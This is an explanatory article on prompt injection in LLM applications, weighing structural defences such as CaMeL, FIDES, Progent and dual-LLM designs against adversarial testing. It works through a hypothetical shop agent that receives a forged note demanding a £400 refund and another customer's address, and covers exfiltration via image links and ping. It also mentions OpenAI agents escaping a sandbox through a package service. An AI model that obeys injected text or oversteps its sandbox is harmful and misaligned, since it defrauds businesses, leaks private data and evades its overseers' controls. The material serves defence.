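# Ordering security measures for LLM applications: structural separation and adversarial testing

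## How LLM applications work and where attacks enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is the software around the model. It sends text to the model and uses the reply, and it has its own data sources, tools, display and permissions. Chatbots, search assistants, coding assistants and email assistants are all LLM applications. Their characteristic security weakness is prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes the model act against the wishes of the application's developer or user. In older software, developers can reliably prevent flaws of this kind by keeping instructions and data in separate channels. Nobody has yet managed to do this inside a language model, so developers choose among partial defences.

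OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk to LLM applications in August. The ranking is based largely on practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible but hard to check, and it means incident counts offer little guidance to a team choosing its first defence.

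### From template to token sequence

The prompt is all the text the model receives for one reply: the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside content. Developers usually write a template with slots, which ordinary code fills while the application runs. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) describes this practice for Handlebars, a templating language whose designers built its safety features for web pages. Handlebars is now the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for LLM applications. A slot may take a support ticket or a retrieved document, and once it is filled, the boundary between the developer's words and someone else's is "purely textual".

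Most current models expect some structure in that text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a software library that runs language models, describes how the library adds it. The developer's code supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing directions, "user" for the person asking, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. The library converts the list into one sequence of tokens, the numbered words, word fragments and symbols that a model reads. Some are control tokens, which show where a message starts and whose it is. The page describes the resulting chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Control tokens are conventions that a model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different control tokens, and either would perform far worse with the wrong set.

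Roles are also ranked. The format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models puts system text first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. When instructions conflict, the model is meant to follow the higher-ranked one, and it does so to the extent that training has made it behave that way. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt; they predict the next token from everything that came before.

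Some direct evidence suggests that role labels only loosely determine how a model represents text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations for identical passages under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then labelled an entire short conversation about gardening as user text. The classifiers still scored the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning on average, and only 2% user text. This case study used one model, gpt-oss-20b, but style also outweighed the label in the other models they examined.

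### A support assistant, step by step

A hypothetical online shop runs a support assistant on its customer mailbox. The assistant reads emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. It is an agent, an LLM application in which the model chooses actions over several steps. The model cannot access the payment system directly. It requests an action by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the action. Each morning an employee, Priya, asks the assistant to deal with the new messages.

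Tom writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid and that he would like his money back. Then:

1. The shop's software builds a prompt from the developer's instructions (refund damaged goods within 30 days, never reveal one customer's details to another), a description of the available tools, Priya's request and the text of Tom's email.
2. The model replies with a tool call for order 4417. The software queries the database and appends the result to the sequence: one kettle, £38, delivered six days ago.
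3. The software sends the whole sequence, now longer, back to the model. The reply is another tool call, for a refund of £38, and the software passes it to the payment provider.
4. On the next pass the model produces a tool call that sends Tom an apology and a confirmation.

OpenAI's guide to its format contains a real prompt with the same structure, for a question about the weather. The system text, instructions, tool list, user's question, tool call and tool's output form one sequence, separated by control tokens.

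A second email arrives the same morning from a customer who bought a £12 phone case and complains that it is scratched. The complaint is followed by a paragraph, worded like a note from the shop's management, stating that the refund on this order should be £400 and that the reply should include the home address of another customer, who is named. The software puts this email into the same slot as Tom's, so the model receives the shop's real rules and the forged note as text in a single sequence.

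The model may well ignore the note and refund £12. Or it may produce a call to refund £400 and another to look up the other customer. If the software executes every call it receives, it will refund the £400 and disclose that customer's address. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since the template filled its slot, the database answered a valid query, and the payment provider received a valid request.

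Attacks can enter through more than the body of the email. An order lookup might return a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout, and that note enters the prompt as a tool result that appears to come from the shop's own database. An attached photograph can also contain text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the handling of a model's output among the weak points, since applications often put that output into a web page or a command without anyone checking it. If Priya's screen automatically loads images from links in a draft reply, displaying the draft can be enough to send data to an outside server.

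### Direct and indirect injection

The name is usually dated to Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of 12 September 2022.

The software developer Simon Willison was responding to examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it.

 

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in programs that query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by joining its own code to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types code can get the database to run it. As Willison later put it, "it's the same root problem, concatenating strings together". Willison (2025) credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the term four months before he did, on 13 May 2022.

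Prompt injection lacks the kind of fix that exists for SQL injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a model interface that worked the same way. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models. David C similarly concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should plan to reduce its likelihood and impact.

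NIST distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the application's primary user, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party who controls something the application will read, and the primary user is often the victim. The phone-case email is indirect because Priya is the user and the sender never uses the assistant. If the shop also put the assistant behind a chat window on its website, a customer who typed the same forged note there would be attempting a direct injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and showed that instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, even when the user could not see them.

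People often confuse jailbreaking with both. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use "jailbreaking" only for getting a model to violate its safety policies, and "prompt injection" for getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. The £400 refund is an example of prompt injection without jailbreaking, because a refund is an ordinary action with no forbidden subject matter, but the person who prompted it had no authority to do so.

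In 2022 a typical target was a chatbot. Willison describes a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that strangers provoked into posting absurd threats. As developers gave models search, email and then the power to act over many steps, the same kind of attack began to reach private data and money, and the attacker no longer needed to be in the conversation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

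### What defenders can do

Structural separation is any arrangement meant to keep untrusted content, which is text an attacker could have written, from acting as instructions. Developers attempt it in three places:

- Marks in the prompt. The shop wraps each email in tags and tells the model to treat everything inside them as information only. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) points out the weakness: the model processes the marks as text too, so crafted content can undermine them.
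- Training. The model's maker trains it to give the developer's instructions precedence over anything in an email or a tool result.
- Code outside the model. Ordinary software decides which actions and data flows to allow, whatever the model's output. The shop's code could reject any refund above the price of the order and restrict lookups to the sender's own purchases.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) distinguishes heuristic defences, such as detection and adversarial training, from system-level isolation. In the shop, marks and training change how likely the model is to output a request for £400, while a price check in code blocks the payment even if the model outputs that request.

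Cutting permissions means reducing what the application can do. The shop could remove the refund tool or make every refund wait for Priya's approval. This overlaps with enforcement in code, but a price check still lets the assistant pay refunds within a rule, whereas removing the tool takes that ability away and makes the assistant less useful.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system to find its failures. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks chosen without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence and to earlier failed attempts. People or software can write either kind. NIST describes one automated setup in which an attacking model writes prompts, a target model answers them and a judge scores the answers. An end-to-end test runs attacks against the deployed application, with its real data paths, tools, permissions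 and display.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The figure means little without its unit. If one person sends a hundred malicious emails and two of them get a £400 refund, the rate is 2% per email but 100% per attacker. NIST cautions that evaluations measure vulnerability "at a particular moment in time".

### The question of order

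OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists the company's protections side by side: model training, monitoring, sandboxing and link checks, red teaming, bug bounties, and user controls such as confirmations before important actions. It also advises users to limit an agent's access to the data a task needs. A company of that size can work on all of these at once. Suppose the shop has two developers and ten working days before launch. They have to choose what to do first, because any day spent writing attacks is taken from work on the refund code.

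The order matters because work on one measure changes the value of work on another. Three days of test attacks might show that forged notes succeed far more often through the delivery-note field than through the email body, and the developers would then know which path to separate first. But if they respond by redesigning the assistant so that one model reads the emails and passes on only an order number and a complaint category, most of the attack results will no longer apply. If the shop then decides that Priya must approve every refund, much of the work of guarding automatic refunds will have been unnecessary. Building defenses before testing can waste work too. The developers might spend a week restricting refunds, then learn on the first afternoon of testing that the serious leak was in the replies.

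There are three common positions on which security measure should come first. The separation-first position is that a team should start by building the boundary between instructions and untrusted content. The testing-first position is that the team should start by attacking the application and use the failures to decide what to build. The permissions-first position is that the team should start by restricting what the application can do, on the assumption that some attack will get through. OWASP's 2026 advice leans towards the permissions-first position. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and to constrain what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. This is a judgement about effectiveness, and it doesn't settle how a team should divide its first ten days.

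Much of the disagreement is over factual questions: what a passed attack test proves, whether a result for a prompt also applies to the whole application, and how well separation works against an attacker who adapts.

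## The case for separating instructions from data first

Supporters of separation argue that the fault lies in the design of LLM applications and exists before anyone writes an attack. The shop's software puts its own refund rules and a stranger's email into one sequence and leaves the model to work out which is which. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, call this an "unsafe-by-design API". The interface takes a single string, so even a developer who uses it as intended mixes commands with data. On this view, developers learn little from a successful attack. The forged note worked because the design let the model treat it as an instruction alongside the shop's rules, and finding more notes that work would lead developers to the same repair.

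Supporters also claim that structural measures cover attacks nobody has thought of. A developer who blocks attacks as they turn up is protected only against wordings that someone has already tried. A check that refuses any refund above the price of the order applies however the request is worded. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and security companies, makes this argument for explicit policies in general. Engineers can check a policy and the code behind it against a specification instead of only trying known attacks. They can also tighten a policy safely, because a version that permits fewer actions still excludes everything the old one did.

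The check protects only the paths it covers. The same paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, in internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off, compromised systems at Hugging Face. The sandbox restricted direct connections, but a shared service for fetching software packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The paper treats this as a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every request must pass through the check. A sceptic could fairly object that complete mediation is hard to build.

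The argument for separating instructions from data first is that it avoids wasted work. If the shop's developers test the assistant and then redesign it, most of their results no longer apply and the new parts haven't been tested against attacks. They have to test again, whereas building first would have let them test once. No comparison of teams that built first with teams that tested first supports this argument. It is also weaker when the redesign is small. For example, adding a price check to the existing refund code would leave most of the earlier tests usable.

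### What ended SQL injection

Chen and colleagues place prompt injection in a class of flaws that dates back to payphones. When a caller hung up, the phone sent a 2600 Hz tone to the exchange on the same channel that carried the voice. Callers discovered that a toy whistle produced the same tone and used it to make free calls. The phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer imitate them by making sounds into the handset.

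SQL injection has the same cause. A careless website might build a database query like this:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + typed_text + "'"
```

A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by SQL code ends the quoted text early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Programmers can search input for stray quotation marks or suspicious keywords, but they have to anticipate every variation. A parameterised query removes that need because the database works out the command's structure before it inserts the typed text as a value.

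*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the history as "detection lost and structure won". It describes the same pattern in other old flaws: processors now block execution of memory that holds data, and websites encode visitors' text so that browsers display it rather than run it. David C, writing for the NCSC, says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of compromises led to better defaults. He gives no figures, and "better defaults" covers more than one technique, but he singles out parameterised queries as a fix for the root problem.

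He tells this history to warn against the comparison. In a database, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce a distinction that the engine already makes. In his view, marking data or training a model to prefer instructions adds that distinction to a technology that lacks it. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority for them. Narisetty and colleagues explain that SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has no grammar that does this. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

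Defenders of separation can accept all of this and move the boundary from the email to the tool call. The email has no grammar that separates commands from data, so no code can parse it reliably. The resulting tool call consists of a tool name and typed arguments, so ordinary code can read `refund(order=5120, amount=400)` without ambiguity. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers must enforce the separation outside the model because they cannot enforce it inside. David C's design advice also favours safeguards outside the model, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

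Unlike a SQL database, which should never act on a surname, the shop's assistant is meant to act on some of what it reads, such as a complaint that warrants a refund. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that, while summarising a software issue, learns from the page that the issue depends on another and reads that one too, which the user would probably welcome. If no outside text could influence any action, the shop's assistant would have nothing to do. The developers therefore have to decide how much influence an email may have and over which actions, a decision they would not face with parameterised queries.

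### Marks in the prompt

The weakest form of separation changes only the text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each of which adds a system prompt warning telling the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

- Delimiting puts a symbol such as << before the document and >> after it.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a character such as ^. The phone-case email might begin "Hello^my^case^arrived^scratched", and the forged note would carry the same marks.
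- Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which looks like gibberish but which a capable model can decode as it works.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can type the closing symbol. Datamarking has no closing symbol to forge. The application can also choose a marker character that ordinary text never contains and delete any copies from incoming messages. Hines and colleagues recommend using encoding only with the most capable models, since weaker ones make decoding mistakes.

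They designed the marks as a continuous signal of where text came from, but Google's experience suggests that the marks work differently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that inserts a token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google's researchers found that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens that normally make up an attack's trigger phrases, and they expected it to work poorly in some languages. If that explanation is right, the marks disrupt the attack's wording more than they identify its source, and an attacker can look for wording that still works when the marks are inserted.

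### Training a model to keep them apart

StruQ, built by Chen and colleagues, changes both the interface and the model. Its front end takes the developer's prompt and the outside data as separate inputs, as a parameterised query does, and joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each begins. It also deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, repeating this until none remains, because removing one copy can join the halves of another.

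The reserved tokens have no effect until the model learns what they mean. Ordinary instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a text predictor learns to carry out requests, teaches it to follow instructions anywhere in its input. Chen and colleagues start with a model that has not been through that stage. Their training data consists of triples: a prompt *p*, some data *d* and a correct response *r*. They leave half of the examples alone. In a quarter, they append the prompt and data of an unrelated example, *p′* and *d′*, to the data:

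(*p*, *d*) → *r* becomes (*p*, *d* + *p′* + *d′*) → *r*

The correct response is still *r*, so the model learns to answer *p* and ignore *p′*. In the last quarter, a fake response and fake delimiters come before *p′*, to imitate attacks that make the first task look finished. Examples with no data part are unchanged.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but changes the training method. In one of its examples, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data contains a description of the function (decide whether a number is prime) followed by an inserted question, "Do dinosaurs exist?" StruQ would train the model only on the right response, the function. SecAlign also includes the wrong response, an answer about dinosaurs, and trains the model to prefer the function. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes this as recasting the defence as preference optimisation,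 a technique that developers otherwise use to fit models to human preferences. SecAlign doesn't need people to judge the responses, because a program inserts the stray question and the response that answers it is always the wrong one.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) replace the two channels with ranks that run from system messages down to tool results, much as in OpenAI's gpt-oss format. The main difficulty is that lower-ranked text often contains instructions the model should follow. If a developer sets up a car-sales bot and a customer writes "use spanish", the bot should switch to Spanish. The paper calls such an instruction aligned. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them. The model should ignore misaligned instructions, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

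For aligned instructions, the training method splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and puts the parts at different ranks. The model learns to write the same poem it would have written if the whole request had come from the top rank. For misaligned instructions, it learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. The method assumes that every instruction in web pages and tool results is misaligned, and a second model, trained to write successful injections, supplies the examples. A successor, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), trains a model on five ranks and treats violations at the top as the most severe.

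The shop's problem doesn't fit this scheme well. The shop's rule is to refund damaged goods within 30 days, and the forged note gives an amount. The two don't contradict each other, so the ranking has no open conflict to resolve. The model also can't ignore the whole email, because it needs the complaint. The developers could add a sentence that caps refunds at the order price. That would create a conflict, which the model would resolve correctly most of the time.

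Christodorescu and colleagues object to protections that work only most of the time. They ask readers to imagine a processor that prevents data from being executed only with some probability. A monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% that an attacker can search for. Training can shrink that remainder, and developers can measure how much is left, but training does not give them grounds to say that a given action cannot happen.

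### Two models with different privileges

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker may take control of the quarantined model at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

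If Priya asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes one, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to Priya. A forged note in the email can corrupt the summary, but the note never reaches the model that can issue refunds. Willison allows one exception: the controller may pass the privileged model an answer that code can verify, such as one category from a fixed list.

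He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one badly designed feature that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat the separation. An attacker can also trick a user into pasting hostile text into a request.

Google DeepMind later found another gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a forged line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker. In the shop, a forged note could not add a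 refund to the plan, but it could still change the amount of a refund already in it.

### The phone-case email in CaMeL

DeepMind's CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model plans the task by writing it as a program in a restricted form of Python before it has seen any untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, that record each value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then return allow or deny with a reason.

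Suppose Priya opens the page for order 5120, the £12 phone case, and asks the assistant to settle the complaint. In simplified code, the planner might write:

```
email = read_message(order_id=5120)
order = lookup_order(5120)
claim = quarantined_llm(
    "Is the item damaged? What refund is due?",
    email,
    output = {damaged: yes_or_no, amount: money})

if claim.damaged:
    refund(order, claim.amount)
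    send_reply(order.customer, "Sorry. Your refund is on its way.")
```

The shop's developers have written this policy in advance:

```
policy refund(order, amount):
    if amount is untrusted and amount > order.price:
        deny "amount comes from outside text and exceeds the price"
    allow
```

The interpreter would then hold these values:

| Value | Content | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
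| Order number | 5120 | Priya's request | Trusted |
| `order.price` | £12 | Shop's records | Trusted |
| `order.delivery_note` | Text typed at checkout | Customer | Untrusted |
| `email` | Complaint and forged note | Sender | Untrusted |
| `claim.damaged` | Yes | Extracted from the email | Untrusted |
| `claim.amount` | £400 | Extracted from the email | Untrusted |

The attack now proceeds as follows:

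1. The planner writes the program from Priya's request and the list of tools. It has not seen the forged note, so the note cannot add a step that looks up the other customer.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it untrusted. It fetches the order and labels the fields separately, because the price comes from the shop and the delivery note comes from a customer.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. Suppose the forged note deceives it completely, so that it returns £400. The interpreter copies the email's label to that number.
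4. The program reaches the `refund` line, and the interpreter runs the policy. The amount is untrusted and exceeds £12, so the policy returns "deny". The payment provider receives no request. The application can stop there, or show Priya the amount and ask her to decide.

The attempt to get the other customer's address failed earlier. The quarantined model has no lookup tool, the email does not contain the address, and the reply is a fixed sentence that the planner wrote.

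If Priya had asked for a £20 refund as a goodwill gesture, that number would have carried her label and the same policy would have allowed it, whereas a plain price cap would have blocked it. A more careful planner would have refunded `order.price` instead of taking an amount from the quarantined model, but the shop's safety does not depend on that choice. The shop remains exposed to ordinary lying, so a customer who invents a scratch still gets £12, as he might from a human clerk.

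Priya's usual request, to deal with all the new messages, is harder because the order number now comes from the email as well. The price still comes from the shop's records, but the sender chose which record, so the untrusted label spreads to the price. The policy can't refuse every refund that involves untrusted data, or Tom would never get his £38. But if it ignored the label on the order number, an attacker could name someone else's £900 order. The developers need an exception, such as accepting an order number from an email when the order belongs to the sender's account, and they could get it wrong.

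Enforcing a policy perfectly does not help if the policy is wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, guarantees that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that passes a test for trust. In its example, a program takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, but the policy tests only whether the subject and body are trusted, so the program sends the message. Willison describes a nearly identical program whose policy tests the recipient, so the interpreter stops if the address is unknown and can ask the user. Both systems enforce their rules correctly, but only the policy Willison describes keeps an attacker from choosing where the message goes. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain these policies.

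*CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL evaluates a policy at each tool call and has no explicit language for rules about a whole run. The shop would therefore have to enforce a rule such as "refund each order at most once" elsewhere, perhaps in the payment code. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that securing each agent with CaMeL does not secure a system in which agents delegate tasks to one another, because an injection that one agent encounters may influence the control flow of another. If the shop had a mail agent that wrote requests to a refund agent, the refund agent might treat those requests as it treats Priya's.

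CaMeL also needs a task that a planner can lay out in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes all the steps and branches before it sees the screen, a quarantined model reads the screenshots, and a redundancy check stops the run if it finds signs of an attack.

### Labels in the ordinary loop: FIDES

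*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one step at a time. Each piece of information carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. When the system combines information, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if *A*, *B* and *C* may read one document and *B*, *C* and *D* may read another, only *B* and *C* may read a summary of both.

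Software checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows information to leave only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader:

recipients ⊆ permitted readers

Microsoft illustrates the second rule's purpose with an attack on coding assistants. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository, asking the assistant to post information from a private repository as a comment. However persuasive the issue is, the check blocks the post because anyone can read the comment, while only a few people may read the private repository.

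Applied naively, these rules would leave the assistant unable to act. Anything in a model's context can affect its output, so once the model has read one customer's email, the system must treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem label explosion, in which every value ends up carrying every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

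FIDES adapts the dual-LLM pattern to prevent this. When a tool result would worsen the label of the model's context, the system stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other results stay visible. To get a fact from a hidden email, the model can send a question to a quarantined model that must answer in a fixed form, and that form becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. The shop could therefore limit an email's influence by accepting an untrusted "yes" to "Is the item damaged?" as grounds for a refund at the recorded price, while refusing any untrusted text.

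Some tasks are hard to handle this way. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", the model must read the list to know what to do, but after reading it, the system may have to refuse the actions it lists. FIDES also leaves a narrow leak, because someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may infer something about the private data behind its choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule that closed the leak would forbid too much ordinary work.

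Separation depends on labelling information correctly when it enters the system. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, and labels now spread automatically through tool calls (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats information as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A developer could easily forget to label the shop's delivery-note field because it sits in the shop's own database.

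### Rules for each call: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a check between it and its tools. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For Priya's request about order 5120, it might read:

```
allow refund     when order_id == 5120 and amount <= 12
allow send_reply when order_id == 5120
```

The software applies any "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks a call that matches no rule. The £400 refund matches none, so the software blocks it. The agent receives a message explaining why, so it can continue with the rest of the task.

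A policy that suits one request will be too loose or too strict for another, so a language model writes the rules from the user's request before it sees untrusted content. During the task it can propose changes as information arrives. Injected text could exploit this to widen the rules. To prevent that, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each new policy *P′* with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

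*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting the developers choose. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that permissions can shrink but not expand without approval. It offers no protection if the approval setting accepts everything.

Progent is easier to add to a finished application than CaMeL or FIDES, but unlike them it doesn't track where values came from. It allows a £12 refund whether the amount came from the shop's records or from a forged note. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. They exclude attacks on the text that an agent writes too, so the shop's replies to customers would need some other protection.

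Rules about tools also require an accurate idea of what each tool can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. This was the right kind of rule, but the developers misjudged `ping`, a command for testing network connections, and let it run without approval. An injected instruction could then smuggle secrets out in the address that `ping` looked up.

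### Six patterns and what they give up

A team can get some of this protection without writing an interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so their patterns deliberately give up generality.

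| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee, and any reasoning about results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Changes of plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | Comparisons between documents, and findings that do not fit the answer format |
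| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined one reads | Plans that depend on the content of a document |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps nobody can set out in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer might have needed |

Plan-then-execute offers only partial protection. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss, a hostile calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. A fixed plan is no safer than the tools in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a file assistant that commits to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and put them on a public drive.

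The action-selector pattern is much harder to attack, since the model never reads the data its actions return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which compares each customer's message with a list of approved requests. The chatbot turns away customers whose requests are reasonable but not on the list. In a database assistant, a model that never sees the results of its query cannot judge whether they answer the question.

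Context-minimisation deals with hostile users, whereas most of the other patterns rely on the user being trustworthy. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to extract a large discount. The application has the model turn the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message from the model's context. The model then writes the quote with access to the current offers but none of the customer's text.

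For a personal email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that fixing the plan early would do little to limit its usefulness, because untrusted messages should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But the shop's assistant handles only complaints, so map-reduce would suit it better. A model without tools would read each email separately and fill in a short form with an order number and one of three categories (damaged, late or other). Ordinary code would check that the order belongs to the sender and refund the recorded price. The forged note could then change only the form for its own email.

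But Tom might want a new lid instead of his money back, or write a second message that makes sense only alongside his first. The form has no place for either, so both would go to "other" and then to Priya. The developers can estimate how often this would happen by sorting last month's mail into the three categories before they write any code.

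## The case for attacking the system first

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all depend on what developers already know. Someone has to label the delivery-note field as untrusted, or realise that `ping` can carry data out of a machine. People who favour testing first doubt that developers know enough at the start. The shop's developers would think of the email body at once but might overlook the delivery note or the image links in a draft reply, both of which an afternoon of attacks could find.

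OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about the company's browser agent, calls finding attacks "a necessary prerequisite for building robust mitigations". OpenAI argues that finding them helps it understand the real risk, exposes gaps in its defences and leads to concrete repairs.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the shop's developers can write a price check without ever having seen a forged note. It fits better where nobody can write an equivalent check, which is nearly the case for Atlas. In its agent mode, the model looks at web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. Hostile text can reach it through emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page. The design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe provide protection by giving up generality,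 which is the main benefit of a browser agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* shows that a planner can lay out some screen-based tasks in advance, but not that it can do so for whatever a user may ask.

OpenAI concedes that firm guarantees against prompt injection are hard to give and that the problem will probably never be fully solved. A company that ships an agent anyway can only lower the share of attacks that succeed, and it needs to run attacks to measure that share.

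### The Atlas loop

OpenAI built its attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The attacker works towards a harmful goal, such as getting the browser agent to send an email its user never asked for:

1. It drafts a piece of text to plant where the agent will read it.
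2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as though it had come across the text during a task.
3. The simulator returns the agent's trace, a full record of its reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker studies the trace, revises the text and runs the simulation again, several times over, before it commits to a final version.

If an attack plan fails at the ninth step, the reasoning trace shows where the agent became suspicious, while a pass-or-fail result would reveal little about the failure. OpenAI withholds these traces from outside users, so its own attacker has more information than a real one would. The company hopes this advantage and its computing power will let it find attacks before anyone else does.

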